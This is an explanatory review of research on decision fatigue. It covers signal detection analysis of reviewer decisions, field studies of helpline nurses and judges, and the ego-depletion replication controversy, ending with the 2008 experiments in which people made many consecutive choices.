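# Decision fatigue: does the quality of human choices fall over a long run of decisions?

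## What decision fatigue claims and how a decline could be measured

Decision fatigue is a claimed decline in the quality of a person's decisions, caused by the decisions they have already made in the same stretch of work. On this view, a doctor who has seen twenty patients since the morning will decide less well about the next one than if that patient had come first. Researchers have looked for the effect mostly in healthcare. Of the 23 articles that Choudhury and Saravanan (2026) selected for *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue*, 13 came from healthcare, five from finance and two from the judiciary. Much of the debate goes back to a study of parole judges, who granted far more requests in the morning and just after a food break. Some writers on healthcare already call for policies to counter the effect.

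Reviewers disagree on what decision fatigue means. Choudhury and Saravanan define it as a fall in the quality of decisions after a long period of deciding. Grignoli, Manoni and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical decision fatigue*, describe a passing disturbance of thought and emotion that can lead to errors. Maier, Powell and colleagues (2025) reviewed 82 papers for their *Systematic review of the effects of decision fatigue in healthcare professionals* and found that researchers defined the term inconsistently and measured it poorly. They propose defining it as a tendency toward less effortful decisions as the burden of earlier, effortful ones builds up. But a person can put less effort into a decision and still get it right, so a study could find the drop in effort that Maier and colleagues describe without finding a drop in quality.

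### Neighbouring ideas

The idea of decision fatigue grew out of ego depletion, the hypothesis that exerting self-control on one task leaves less of it for the next. Any act of self-control should cause ego depletion, even one that involves no choice, whereas decision fatigue comes specifically from making decisions. Ego depletion has done poorly in large replications, but decision fatigue could occur even if that hypothesis is wrong. People might become less willing to make an effort after many decisions without using up a limited supply of self-control.

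Mental fatigue is the tiredness and unwillingness to keep making an effort that follow long mental work of any kind. Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, treat decision fatigue as a special case of mental fatigue. They reason that hard decisions take effort, since one has to gather information and weigh the options, and that long effort becomes unpleasant. A tired person therefore makes less effort and falls back on rules of thumb and on whatever option seems easy or safe.

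By that reasoning, though, four hours of translating should impair judgment as much as four hours of triage. To show that deciding is the cause, a study would have to compare people who had made decisions with people who had done other mental work that was equally long and hard. Ordinary court and clinic records contain no such comparison group, so a decline in the quality of the decisions they record would, at best, be evidence of general mental fatigue.

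The vigilance decrement is the fall in detection of rare targets as a monitoring task goes on. The psychologist Norman Mackworth reported it in 1948, after asking people to watch a clock hand for occasional irregular jumps. Klein and Feltmate (2025) recount in their history *The vigilance decrement* that the decline was robust after the first half hour. A telephone call or a half-hour break could reduce or remove it, but urging people to pay attention had no effect. Mackworth's watchers rarely had to act, whereas a triage nurse has to settle every case. The two kinds of work overlap when someone checks a long run of mostly sound items for the occasional faulty one.

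Choice overload is difficulty caused by too many options within one decision, such as a shopper's choice among forty kinds of jam. Decision fatigue may instead set in after many decisions, even if the shopper only chooses between two jams forty times. The literature does not always distinguish the two. *The Effect of Decision Fatigue on Food Choices*, a narrative review from 2025, separates decision fatigue from general tiredness but gives "choice overload" as another name for decision fatigue.

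### What "worse" can mean

A person's decisions can get worse in three ways. They can drift toward the default, the option that takes the least effort or changes nothing, such as refusing a request or giving one's usual answer. They can become inconsistent, so that two similar cases get different answers. They can also become less accurate when compared with a known answer, as when an analyst's earnings forecasts are further from the earnings the company later reports.

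Most studies measure only the drift toward the default, because records usually show what somebody decided but seldom whether it was right. In *Clinical decisions and time since rest break* (2019), Allan, Johnston and colleagues studied nurses on a Scottish medical helpline and counted a decision as conservative if the nurse sent the caller to another health professional by an urgent route within 12 hours. They reasonably called this the easy option, because the nurse hands over responsibility and does not have to explain to the caller how to manage at home. But the measure counts a referral the same whether or not the caller needed it. Choudhury and Saravanan go further, listing a fall in orders for PSA tests, a blood test used in screening for prostate cancer, as ineffective decision-making. Fewer tests could mean that doctors missed patients who needed one, or that they stopped ordering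 unnecessary tests.

The default also differs between workplaces. For a parole judge it is refusal, and for a helpline nurse it is referral. Andersson and colleagues complain that the direction of the effect is rarely obvious beforehand but easy to explain afterwards. In their data on telephone calls, a tired nurse might have shorter calls because she asks fewer questions, or longer ones because she needs more time to take in each answer. Either result would have fitted the theory, so they did not use call length to test it.

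Inconsistency is harder to study because the same case, or a close match, has to come up at different points in the sequence. It can also leave averages unchanged. A reviewer who becomes erratic may approve some cases she would have refused earlier and refuse about as many that she would have approved.

### Criterion and discrimination

Signal detection theory separates a change of standards from a loss of skill. Suppose a reviewer has to accept good items and reject bad ones. Good items look better to her on average, but some bad items look better than some good ones. She accepts every item that looks good enough, and how good it must look is her criterion. Her discrimination is how well she tells good items from bad ones, whatever share of items she accepts.

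Both quantities come from two observable rates: the share of good items that she accepts (the hit rate, H) and the share of bad items that she accepts (the false-alarm rate, F). *The differential effect of chronological age and brain age on cognitive fatigue* (2026) uses the standard formulas:

- discrimination: d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- criterion: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so z(0.80) is about 0.84 and z(0.20) is about −0.84. A d′ of zero means the reviewer cannot tell good from bad, and a higher c means she is stricter.

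Suppose half the items are good. We can compare the reviewer at the start of the day with two versions of her in the afternoon.

| | Good items accepted | Bad items accepted | All items accepted | d′ | c | Decisions correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the day | 80% | 20% | 50% | 1.68 | 0 | 80% |
| Afternoon, stricter criterion | 69% | 12% | 40.5% | 1.67 | 0.34 | 78.5% |
| Afternoon, weaker discrimination | 70% | 30% | 50% | 1.05 | 0 | 70% |

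Acceptance rates alone cannot show a loss of quality. If the reviewer becomes stricter but still tells good items from bad as well as she did in the morning, her acceptance rate drops by almost ten percentage points. A chart of it would look like a clear case of decision fatigue, although her errors over 200 items rise only from 40 to 43. If she instead gets worse at telling good items from bad, her errors rise from 40 to 60 while her acceptance rate stays the same.

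A stricter criterion can even increase accuracy. If only one item in five is good, the same shift, which lowers the acceptance rate from 80% to 69% for good items and from 20% to 12% for bad ones, raises the share of correct decisions from 80% to about 84%, because most of the items should be rejected. Whether the shift does harm depends on how common good items are and which kind of error is worse.

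Research on vigilance shows how long such an ambiguity can last. In 1963 two pairs of researchers applied signal detection theory to the vigilance decrement. Broadbent and Gregory found that watchers became stricter about what they reported, while Mackworth and Taylor found that they became worse at telling targets from everything else. According to Klein and Feltmate, reviews in the 1970s mostly favoured the explanation that watchers became stricter. A 1995 meta-analysis of 42 studies found that discrimination declined across a wide range of tasks, but more recent work has challenged that finding.

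Lost discrimination and a stricter criterion are hard to tell apart, partly because people in these experiments raise very few false alarms. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, explain that a loss of discrimination lowers hits and raises false alarms, whereas a stricter criterion lowers both. If a watcher raises almost no false alarms to begin with, the number has no room to fall, and a stricter criterion can look like lost discrimination. Klein and Feltmate add that some watchers may stop looking for a while. They would then report fewer real targets and fewer false ones, which is hard to distinguish from a stricter criterion combined with weaker discrimination.

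### Other reasons for a downward curve

A laboratory can at least count false alarms. A typical set of court or clinic records has only the overall acceptance rate, which depends on three things at once:

acceptance rate = p × H + (1 − p) × F

where p is the share of good items. Even if H and F never move, the rate falls when p falls. The reviewer in the example accepts half of all items when half of them are good. If only a third of the afternoon's items are good, she accepts 40% of them without having changed in any way, which is almost exactly the drop that a stricter criterion produced.

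The mix of cases often changes over a session, partly because somebody has put them in order. A clerk may group cases by type, or put the strongest or most urgent ones first. Allan and colleagues mention non-random ordering as a likely explanation for some or all of the pattern among the parole judges. They chose to study a helpline partly because its nurses could not know or control which call came next.

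Randomly assigning cases to staff does not remove differences between the cases that arrive at different hours. On the Swedish helpline that Andersson and colleagues studied, nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8% of calls at around eight in the morning, 19.3% at around six in the evening and 21.1% at around midnight. The researchers think this rise is more likely to reflect differences in the calls than caution among tired nurses, for instance because ordinary surgeries close in the evening and people then ring the helpline about other things. They remark that one could have argued for decision fatigue from this pattern in good faith.

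When a reviewer chooses to stop for a break can also change the approval rate over a session. Suppose approvals take longer than refusals, and a reviewer doesn't start a case that looks long when her lunch break is near. The last cases before lunch will then be mostly quick refusals, because she has left the cases she would have approved until after the break, not because she has become harsher.

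Each case may also be judged against the one before it, so that an average application seems weak after an excellent one and strong after a poor one. If the order is random, this contrast should make decisions more favorable about as often as less favorable, so it would not by itself produce a steady slope. It could still make the first decision of a session differ from the rest, because no case comes before it, and it would add to any slope that comes from an ordered list.

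Finally, people improve with practice. Klein and Feltmate describe a 1961 symposium on vigilance at which one participant reported that practice from one day to the next led to more correct detections and fewer false ones. Practice can therefore hide a decline, because growing skill can offset growing tiredness. It can also lower the acceptance rate while decisions get better. If one item in five is good, and a reviewer improves from 80% hits and 20% false alarms to 85% and 10%, her acceptance rate falls from 32% to 25% while her share of correct decisions rises from 80% to 89%.

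### Stand-ins for fatigue

Researchers rarely measure the fatigue itself. Grignoli and colleagues found 43 papers on decision fatigue among doctors, 25 of them empirical, and only one had measured it directly, with a short questionnaire. Other researchers have to use something in the records that should accompany fatigue.

Ordinal position is a case's place in the sequence, counted from the start of work or from the last break. It comes closest to the definition of decision fatigue because it counts decisions, although it gives trivial and difficult cases the same weight. In most workplaces it also increases as the day goes on, so anything else that changes over the day changes with it.

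Time of day is the easiest stand-in to obtain and probably the weakest. It also reflects sleepiness, meals and daily patterns in who turns up and with what problems. Using it means treating a nurse who started at six and one who started at two as equally tired at three in the afternoon.

Using time since a break as the measure also assumes that breaks restore people. Its advantage is that breaks fall at different hours, so a researcher can compare decisions made shortly before and after one. But people may take breaks when work is slack or after a difficult case, and the records may not show when breaks happened. Allan and colleagues counted any gap of 15 minutes or more between calls as a break. Andersson and colleagues, who also had to infer breaks from gaps between calls, warn that some of these gaps may have been time spent on paperwork.

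These stand-ins can give different results for the same people. Allan and colleagues analysed four measures separately: calls and hours since the last break, and calls and hours since the start of the shift. Each analysis allowed for the hour of the day. The nurses' decisions changed with both measures taken from the last break, but showed no significant relation to either measure taken from the start of the shift. This could be a sign that breaks work. It also means that a researcher who measured only from the start of the shift would have found no significant relation.

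A better approach is to compare people with different levels of fatigue at the same hour. Andersson and colleagues could do this because the Swedish nurses' shifts overlapped. In the early afternoon, nurses near the end of a morning shift took calls from the same queue as nurses who had just arrived.

### Effect sizes and strength of evidence

Studies of decision fatigue report results in several units. Cohen's d is the difference between two group means divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. An odds ratio is the odds of an outcome in one condition divided by its odds in another. If the outcome rises from 40% to 50%, the odds rise from 0.67 to 1, which gives a ratio of 1.5. Andersson and colleagues treat that rise as equivalent to a d of 0.20, and designed their study to detect an effect of about that size.

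Odds ratios are easy to misread because the same ratio produces a different change in percentage points depending on the starting rate. An odds ratio of 1.5 raises a rate of 40% by ten percentage points. On the Scottish helpline, where 77.9% of decisions were conservative overall, it would add only about six.

A Bayes factor is how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under another. An ordinary significance test that finds nothing can't distinguish between no effect and a study too small to detect one, whereas a Bayes factor can provide evidence for no effect. Andersson and colleagues set a Bayes factor of 10 as their main criterion for conclusive evidence before they had access to the data. They did this in a registered report, a study whose methods and analysis a journal reviews and accepts before anyone knows the results. Fixing the analysis in advance matters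 because there are several stand-ins for fatigue to choose from, and the default can lie in either direction. A researcher who makes those choices after seeing the data has many chances to find a slope that fits the hypothesis.

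## The theory that self-control runs down, and its laboratory replications

The idea of decision fatigue grew out of ego depletion, a hypothesis that began with a pattern the psychologist Roy Baumeister noticed in other people's research. In *The Triumph of Ego Depletion*, he recalls that people's self-control seemed to weaken the longer they exercised it. Navy personnel could not stay attentive to a sonar screen indefinitely, even when missing a submarine might kill them. People who tried to diet and quit smoking at the same time did badly at both. Baumeister suspected that self-control runs on some kind of energy, and in 1998 he and his colleagues published the experiments that gave ego depletion its name.

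### The strength model and the two-task experiment

Their theory, the strength model, holds that every act of self-control draws on one limited supply, which takes time to recover. Resisting a biscuit, hiding one's anger and concentrating on a dull page all use it. The model therefore predicts that exerting self-control in one task will impair it in a quite different task soon afterwards. It predicts decision fatigue only with the further assumption that making choices uses the same supply.

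Researchers have mostly tested the model with a two-task experiment, which *Self-reports from behind the scenes* describes:

1. The experimenter randomly assigns people to a depletion group or a control group.
2. Both groups do much the same thing, but only the depletion group has to use self-control. For example, everyone watches an emotional film clip, and the depletion group must also suppress their emotions.
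3. Everyone then does an identical task that requires self-control. A common choice is the Stroop task, in which people see a colour word such as "BLUE" printed in red and have to name the colour of the print.
4. The experimenter compares the two groups on this last task. If the depletion group does worse, that is the depletion effect.

Random assignment means that the groups should not differ beforehand. Changing the task halfway also rules out boredom with one activity as an explanation. But hiding one's feelings may leave a person annoyed as well as depleted, so a difference between the groups would not by itself show that self-control had run down.

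### The early evidence and the correction for publication bias

Martin Hagger, a health psychologist, had trouble reproducing the effect in his own laboratory. He recalls in *Developing an open science 'mindset'* that many other laboratories had succeeded, so he and his colleagues pooled the published experiments in a 2010 meta-analysis. The meta-analysis covered 198 experiments with 10,782 people and found an average effect of d = 0.62, according to *How to Make Nothing Out of Something*. With an effect that large, the average person in the depletion group does worse than about 73% of the control group.

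The experiments were small, however, averaging about 54 people each, or 27 per group. At that size, a difference is statistically significant only if the observed d is above roughly 0.55. If journals print mainly significant results, the average published effect will be high whatever the true effect is.

Carter and McCullough (2014), in *Publication bias and the limited strength model of self-control*, looked for publication bias in the data from Hagger's meta-analysis. One way is to plot each experiment's effect against its standard error, which is large when the sample is small. Without bias, small and large experiments should find about the same effect on average. If small experiments are published only when they happen to find a big effect, the published effects will rise with the standard error. Extending a line through the points to a standard error of zero then estimates what an experiment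 with no sampling error would have found. Carter and McCullough found very strong signs of publication bias, and their corrected effect was no different from zero.

They also used an "incredibility index", which compares the number of significant results with the number expected from experiments of that size. Even if the true effect size were 0.62, only about six in ten experiments with 27 people per group would produce a significant result.

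This sort of correction for publication bias can go wrong, because small experiments might find bigger effects for other reasons. For instance, a researcher who spends an hour with each person can tire them more. *Cognitive Reserve?*, a later review, notes that one form of the correction reversed the sign of the effect, which looks more like imprecision than evidence that self-control improves with use. But publication bias would have to be enormous to produce the whole literature if there were no effect. Only about one experiment in forty would find a significant effect in the predicted direction, so each published success would require about 39 unpublished failures. That number would be far smaller if researchers tried several outcome measures and reported the one that worked.

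Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2014) argued in *It is premature to regard the ego-depletion effect as "Too Incredible"* that it was too early to dismiss the effect. The next year, Carter and colleagues published new meta-analyses that included unpublished studies. According to *Understanding Performance Decrements in a Letter-Canceling Task*, they found a reliable effect only when the outcome was a standardised test score. *How to Make Nothing Out of Something* objects that Carter's team excluded most of the relevant published work and included unpublished studies from a small group of investigators, and that even so their broadest uncorrected average effect was 0.43. The objection to how they selected studies may be fair, but an average that isn't corrected for publication bias can't rule that bias out.

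Some researchers had meanwhile repeated the popular tasks. *Failure to Replicate Depletion of Self-Control* describes four studies, two with community samples and two with young adults, that found no depletion effect. None of the differences were significant, and nearly all were in the opposite direction to the theory's prediction. Settling the dispute about which old experiments to trust required large new ones, with a commitment to publish the results whatever they were.

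### Three replications with short tasks

Hagger and Chatzisarantis organised the earliest of these, *A multilab preregistered replication of the ego-depletion effect*, a 2016 registered report from 23 laboratories with 2,141 people. The laboratories repeated a computerised experiment from 2014 that had found an effect. As the Association for Psychological Science explains in *Replication Project Investigates Self-Control as Limited Resource*, people watched words on a screen and pressed a button when they saw the letter "e". The depletion group had to hold back if the "e" was near a vowel. Everyone then saw sets of three digits and pressed the number key for the digit that differed from the other two. The 2 in "121" is in second place, so its value and position match, but in "112" it is in third place and people had to ignore its position.

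The average effect was d = 0.04, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.15. Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2016), in *Misguided Effort with Elusive Implications*, report that all but one of the laboratories had predicted a real effect. Only three found an effect that differed from zero, and one of those three effects was in the opposite direction.

The letter task may have been a poor choice, so *A Multilab Replication of the Ego Depletion Effect* (Dang, Barker and colleagues, 2021) used a pair of tasks that had recently produced an effect of 0.48 in a preregistered experiment. Twelve laboratories tested 1,775 people. The depletion group named the print colours of 256 colour words, three-quarters of which were printed in a conflicting colour. For the control group, the word and colour always matched.

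Everyone then did an antisaccade task. A sign flashed on one side of the screen, and a letter appeared on the other for a tenth of a second. People had to report the letter, which is hard for anyone who has looked at the flash. The depletion group made slightly more errors (d = 0.10, interval 0.01 to 0.19) and was slower by the same standardised amount.

In this replication, 340 participants, about a fifth of the total, made so many errors that they might have been guessing. When the researchers excluded them, the effect on reaction time rose to 0.16, while the effect on errors stayed at 0.10. The larger figure calls for caution because the researchers had not planned this exclusion in advance, and their main outcome was errors, not speed.

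Kathleen Vohs, who has often written with Baumeister, and Brandon Schmeichel led the largest of the three replications. Both were defenders of the theory. For *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (2021), they and their colleagues asked experts on depletion to propose tasks and let the participating laboratories rate how well each would work. Thirty-six laboratories tested 3,531 people with one of two procedures. Independent analysts ran the planned tests before Vohs and Schmeichel saw the data.

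In 20 laboratories, people crossed out every "e" on a page for seven minutes. They then worked on a new page for eight minutes. The control group carried on as before, while the depletion group followed complicated rules about nearby vowels. Afterwards everyone tried to trace three figures without lifting the pen or going over a line twice. Two of the figures were impossible, and the researchers recorded how many attempts people made and how long they kept trying, up to 20 minutes.

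The other 16 laboratories had people write for five minutes about a recent trip. The depletion group could not use any word containing the letters A or N. Everyone then answered questions that call for a reasoned guess, such as how many seeds a watermelon has.

Across both procedures the effect was d = 0.06, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.14. On the guessing task it was close to zero (d = 0.01). On the figures task, the depletion group gave up about 27 seconds earlier than the control group, which lasted nearly 17 minutes. That one difference was significant (d = 0.15), but the two groups made almost the same number of attempts.

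Vohs and colleagues also calculated a Bayes factor, and found that the data were 4.4 times more probable if there is no effect than if there is one of the size they expected. They centred that expectation on d = 0.30, about halfway between the estimates from the early meta-analysis (0.62) and the 2016 replication (0.04). So the result counts against a moderate effect, but an effect of 0.08 would fit the data quite well.

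They had also excluded 30% of the participants under rules fixed beforehand, many of them for making too many errors on the letter task or not being native speakers. In an exploratory analysis that included everyone, the effect was 0.08 and statistically significant, though the Bayes factor no longer favoured either hypothesis.

Several other replication attempts had similar results. *Searching for the bottom of the ego well*, for example, reports no depletion effect in Many Labs 3, another project that pooled data from many laboratories. An effect of about 0.1 may exist, but the usual early experiment was too small to detect it reliably. Dang and colleagues calculate that an 80% chance of finding an effect of 0.10 requires 1,571 people per group. With 27 per group, the chance is about 6%, barely above the 5% chance of a false positive when there is no effect.

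### Did the tasks deplete anyone?

Defenders of the theory replied that the 2016 replication had not tested it. In Baumeister's original letter task, people first practised crossing out every "e" and later had to override the habit. The 2016 version left out the practice. According to Hagger and Chatzisarantis, Baumeister and Vohs objected that such a task leaves people with "nothing to override".

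Hagger and Chatzisarantis disagree with Baumeister about who chose the task. The magazine Discover quotes them as saying that they followed his recommendation. Baumeister says they turned down everything he suggested because they wanted something quick to run on a computer. He says he then passed on a task that a colleague had found and that he knew nothing about.

Participants' ratings offer the defenders some support. Dang (2016), in a commentary on *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, reanalysed data from 2,058 people and found that the depletion group was hardly more tired than the control group. He also found that within the depletion group, people who reported putting more effort into the letter task were slower and more erratic on the digit task. He interpreted this as a depletion effect among the people the task had actually depleted.

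But nobody assigned those people to make more effort. Someone who finds the letter rules hard may also be slow at picking out digits, and would have been just as slow after an easy task. The control group's letter task was easy for everyone, so you couldn't tell from their effort who struggles with such tasks, which could explain why effort and speed were related only in the other group. Dang also checked ratings of difficulty, fatigue and frustration, and none showed the same pattern.

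Hagger and Chatzisarantis replied that withholding a response to an "e" under time pressure takes self-control even without a practised habit, and that earlier experimenters had used the task in this form. They added that the task lasted about as long as those in many experiments that had found the effect. The second point seems to me to have greater consequences.

If a few minutes of work is too little to deplete anyone's self-control, then depletion can't explain the early positive results, which came from tasks of the same length. The obvious alternative explanation is publication bias.

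The later replications also asked people how they felt, so one can compare how much the depletion task tired them with how much worse they did afterwards:

| | Extra tiredness in the depletion group (d) | Worse performance afterwards (d) |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 replication, letter task | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Dang and colleagues, Stroop task | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Vohs and colleagues, letter and writing tasks | 0.24 | 0.06 |

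All three tasks tired people only a little, so these results don't show what would happen to people who were exhausted. But the strength model is about exerting self-control, and by that standard the manipulation used by Vohs and colleagues worked. Before the analysis, they had chosen ratings of effort and difficulty as their main check. The depletion group's ratings were far higher, and the difference was largest (d = 3.09) after writing without the letters A and N. Yet this procedure had an effect of only 0.01 on the next task.

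Englert and Bertrams (2021), in *Again, No Evidence for or Against the Existence of Ego Depletion*, still regard the test as evidence for neither side. In an exploratory analysis, Vohs and colleagues did find a larger effect among people who said the task had fatigued them. That result has the same weakness as Dang's reanalysis, since people were not randomly assigned to feel fatigued. A better test would make the task itself more tiring.

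### Half an hour instead of a few minutes

In *Revisiting Ego Depletion*, Dang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) had people work at a demanding antisaccade task for 30 to 40 minutes, then tested them on a go/no-go task, in which people respond to some signals and hold back on others. Across 14 samples with 2,078 people, some in laboratories and some online, the effect size was between 0.31 and 0.35. It hardly varied between samples, and the Bayes factor in favour of the effect was above 700.

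This is the best evidence so far that self-control gets worse after use. An effect of 0.33 standard deviations means that the average person in the depletion group did worse than about 63% of the control group. The difference is modest, but it is several times what the short tasks produced.

Baumeister takes the multi-laboratory tests as a vindication, counting two complete and two partial successes among them. He also argues that hundreds of positive findings cannot be luck, because luck would have produced just as many in the opposite direction. That argument works only if researchers publish reversed results as readily as positive ones. Reversed results were fairly common in the replication by Vohs and colleagues, which reported every laboratory's result. Of the 36 laboratories, 13 found an effect below zero.

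Michael Inzlicht, a psychologist who had proposed a rival theory with Schmeichel in 2012, also finds the new result convincing but draws a different conclusion. In *Congratulations, You've Discovered Fatigue*, he argues that half an hour of hard concentration produces ordinary mental fatigue, which researchers had studied for a century before anyone spoke of ego depletion. The original theory held that a few minutes of self-control could reduce a special supply. In his view, the new test doesn't support the more than 1,000 earlier studies of depletion, most of which used brief tasks, and researchers would have to rerun each one with a longer task and about 320 people.

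Inzlicht's reading fits the results better. The short tasks had effects close to zero in thousands of people, and a success with a task several times as long does not change that. It is less clear that length explains the difference, because the experiments also used different tasks. A direct test would vary only the length and check whether the effect grows. *Ego Does Not Deplete over Time* (2025) reports an experiment that looked for such growth. The researchers expected that pairing one attention task with a more demanding one would hurt performance, and increasingly so as the session went on, but they found no evidence of depletion.

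### Conserving energy instead of running out

Baumeister now thinks that depleted people notice their energy getting lower and hold back to protect what is left, much as a tired runner slows down but can still sprint for a prize. He dropped his earlier claim that their energy had run out after finding that they could perform well again if offered a good incentive, which they could not have done with no energy left. They were "extra depleted" afterwards.

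The revision makes the theory harder to refute. Worse performance on the later task can be explained as conserving energy, while equally good performance can be explained by saying that the task mattered enough for people to spend energy on it, or that the earlier task did not deplete them. Baumeister says that very few experiments have genuinely failed to replicate the effect, by which he means that they created the depleted state and found no consequences. Unless he specifies beforehand how to recognise that state, any failure can be attributed to not having created it. If ratings of effort are the criterion, the experiment using the writing task of Vohs and colleagues counts as a genuine failure. If only tiredness counts, a defender would have to say how much is enough.

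The claim that people are extra depleted afterwards can be tested with three tasks instead of two. Everyone would do 40 minutes of tiring work and then a task that needs self-control, with a randomly chosen half paid by results. Everyone would then do a third task, which would also need self-control but would be unpaid and not announced in advance. If people have been conserving energy, the paid group should do better than the unpaid group on the second task and worse on the third. If the paid group did better on the second task and no worse on the third, that would be strong evidence against the conservation theory.

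A successful replication would not prove that self-control draws on a supply of energy, because people who have just worked harder may only be more fed up. An experimenter could test between these explanations by warning some people that a demanding task is coming. People who are saving energy should hold back more after the warning, while people who are only fed up have no reason to.

### Effort as a cost

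Inzlicht and Schmeichel's 2012 theory explains declining self-control without assuming a limited supply. As Dang and colleagues summarise it, effortful control is unpleasant, and the unpleasantness accumulates until people avoid exerting more control and become keener on things they enjoy. They are still able to make the effort but are less willing to.

In the replication by Vohs and colleagues, the depletion group reported being as motivated as the control group. The data were about 34 times more probable if depletion did not reduce motivation than if it did. This result went against the prediction drawn from Inzlicht and Schmeichel's theory, but it does little to explain why performance falls, because performance hardly fell in this study.

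Robert Kurzban and colleagues offered a related explanation in 2013, based on opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative a person gives up by doing something. A person can concentrate on only a few things at once, so concentrating on a form means not thinking about a friend's message or next week's holiday. On this account, the feeling of effort signals that attention might be worth more elsewhere. If the person keeps finding nothing new in the form and still has the message to read, the feeling grows and their attention drifts.

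This account predicts that performance depends on what else people could be doing. They should tire of a dull task sooner with a phone on the desk than in an empty room, even after doing the same work. Under the strength model, the phone should matter only if resisting it uses self-control. Experimenters could address that possibility by keeping the phone out of view until the outcome task begins.

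The opportunity-cost account is hard to test because it is hard to measure how much people value the things they are not doing. Inferring that value from their drifting attention is circular, since the value is supposed to explain the drift. The account also needs a reason why the balance between the current task and its alternatives should shift steadily over a day, since a doctor's alternatives may be no more attractive at four o'clock than they were at nine.

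### Rational inattention

Economists describe more exactly what happens when attention takes effort, using the theory of rational inattention, which Christopher Sims introduced. In this theory, a person can learn as much as they like about a case before deciding, but each unit of information takes effort to acquire. They weigh that effort against the benefit of a better decision, and accept some mistakes because avoiding them would take more effort than it is worth.

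Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay worked out what such a person would do when choosing among a few options. The probability of choosing option *a* in a given case follows the rule

P(a) ∝ p(a) · exp(u(a)/λ)

where

- p(a) is how often the person chooses *a* across all cases, which works like a habit or a starting inclination;
- u(a) is the payoff from choosing *a* in this particular case;
- λ is the cost of information.

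The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so each option's probability is its right-hand side divided by the total for all options, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. If λ is close to zero, the payoffs dominate and the person nearly always picks the best option. If λ is very large, exp(u/λ) is close to 1 for every option, so the person follows their habit regardless of the case.

Take a reviewer who accepts 40% of items overall. She gains 2 points for accepting a good item, loses 2 for accepting a bad one, and gets 0 for rejecting anything. With λ = 1, the calculation for a good item is

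0.4 · e² / (0.4 · e² + 0.6) = 2.96 / 3.56 ≈ 83%

For a bad item, e² becomes e⁻², and the probability of accepting it is 8%. If looking closely takes twice as much effort, so that λ = 2, and her habit stays at 40%, she accepts 64% of good items and 20% of bad ones.

In the full model, however, p is not fixed. The reviewer chooses it too, and it has to match the share of items she really accepts. With λ = 1, a share of 40% is right if about 42% of the items are good. If the mix stays the same when λ rises to 2, her best choice is to accept fewer:

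| | Good items accepted | Bad items accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 1 | 83% | 8% | 2.35 | 0.21 |
| λ = 2, habit held at 40% | 64% | 20% | 1.22 | 0.24 |
| λ = 2, habit chosen again (34%) | 58% | 16% | 1.21 | 0.41 |

If her habit stays fixed, nearly all of the change comes from her getting worse at telling good items from bad ones. If she can adjust it, she also becomes stricter, because most items are bad and rejecting is safer when she has not looked closely. If λ went above about 6.5, she would reject everything without looking.

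In the model, a single cause can therefore produce both a drift toward the default and a loss of accuracy. The direction of the drift depends on the payoffs and the mix of cases. If 58% of the items were good instead of 42%, the same rise in λ would make her accept more. A researcher who knows the payoffs and the mix can predict in advance which way a tired person will lean, and test that prediction.

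The rule divides every payoff by λ, so doubling the payoffs cancels a doubling of λ. An incentive could therefore restore a tired person's performance even if no reserve of energy exists. But nothing in the model makes λ rise with the number of decisions. Anyone who uses it to explain decision fatigue is assuming that attention takes more effort as a session goes on, and still has to show this.

### Minutes of self-control and hours of decisions

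The failed replications undermine one argument for decision fatigue, which is that a few acts of self-control use up a general supply and a few hard choices would do the same. If writing for several minutes without using two common letters has no measurable effect on the next task, there is little reason to expect one difficult patient to impair a doctor's judgment of the next. The replications also show how an effect supported by hundreds of positive results can shrink to almost nothing when laboratories report everything they find, which is a reason to be careful with any large collection of small studies on decision fatigue.

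The three large replications with short tasks do not show what happens after hours of work. People spent eight minutes on the complicated letter rules, and a four-hour clinic lasts 30 times as long. None of the depletion tasks consisted of making one decision after another either. People pressed buttons, named colours, crossed out letters or wrote a story.

The 2025 result makes a decline after long work more plausible, but that study did not measure the quality of decisions either. It found that people who had concentrated for half an hour became somewhat worse at holding back a button press. Whether they would also become worse at judging a parole request or a set of symptoms depends on how much those judgments need the same kind of control, and on how hard people try when the answer matters.

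## Experiments in which people make many choices in a row

*Making Choices Impairs Subsequent Self-Control* (Vohs, Baumeister and colleagues, 2008) reports a series of small experiments that compared people who made many choices with people who did something similar without choosing. The researchers reasoned from the strength model that choosing draws on the same supply as self-control, so people who have just made many choices should give up sooner on something unpleasant.

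### Choosing compared with rating and reading

In one experiment, half the students made 292 choices between products, such as a red T-shirt or a black one, or a T-shirt or a candle. The other half only reported how often they had used the products. The experimenter then offered everyone 20 small cups of a drink made with vinegar and paid five cents for each cup they drank. The students who had made choices drank about two cups each, and the others drank nearly eight.

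Five more experiments varied the choices, the comparison task or the test of self-control. The values of d below are calculated from the test statistics that Vohs and colleagues reported.

| People | Choosers | Comparison group | Outcome (choosers v. comparison) | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Chose between products and between jobs | Rated their use of the products | Cups of vinegar drink: 2.1 v. 7.7 | 1.35 |
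| 30 | Same choices | Wrote opinions of eight advertisements | Cups of vinegar drink: 1.9 v. 6.9 | 1.01 |
| 25 | Chose between products | Wrote opinions of eight advertisements | Seconds with an arm in ice water: 28 v. 67 | 0.98 |
| 24 | Chose courses for their degree | Read and thought about the courses | Minutes practising for a maths test: 8.4 v. 11.4 | 0.99 |
| 40 | Made 35 choices about how their psychology course would be taught | Read the same material | Minutes on impossible puzzles: 9.1 v. 12.3 | 0.84 |
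| 40 | Made similar choices for 12 minutes | Read the same material for 12 minutes | Minutes practising multiplication: 14.7 v. 17.8 | 0.71 |

The later experiments in the series were better designed. From the ice-water experiment onwards, the person recording the outcome usually did not know which group a student was in. In the last experiment in the table, both groups also spent the same time on the opening task. The choosers in that experiment stopped earlier and made more errors per sum.

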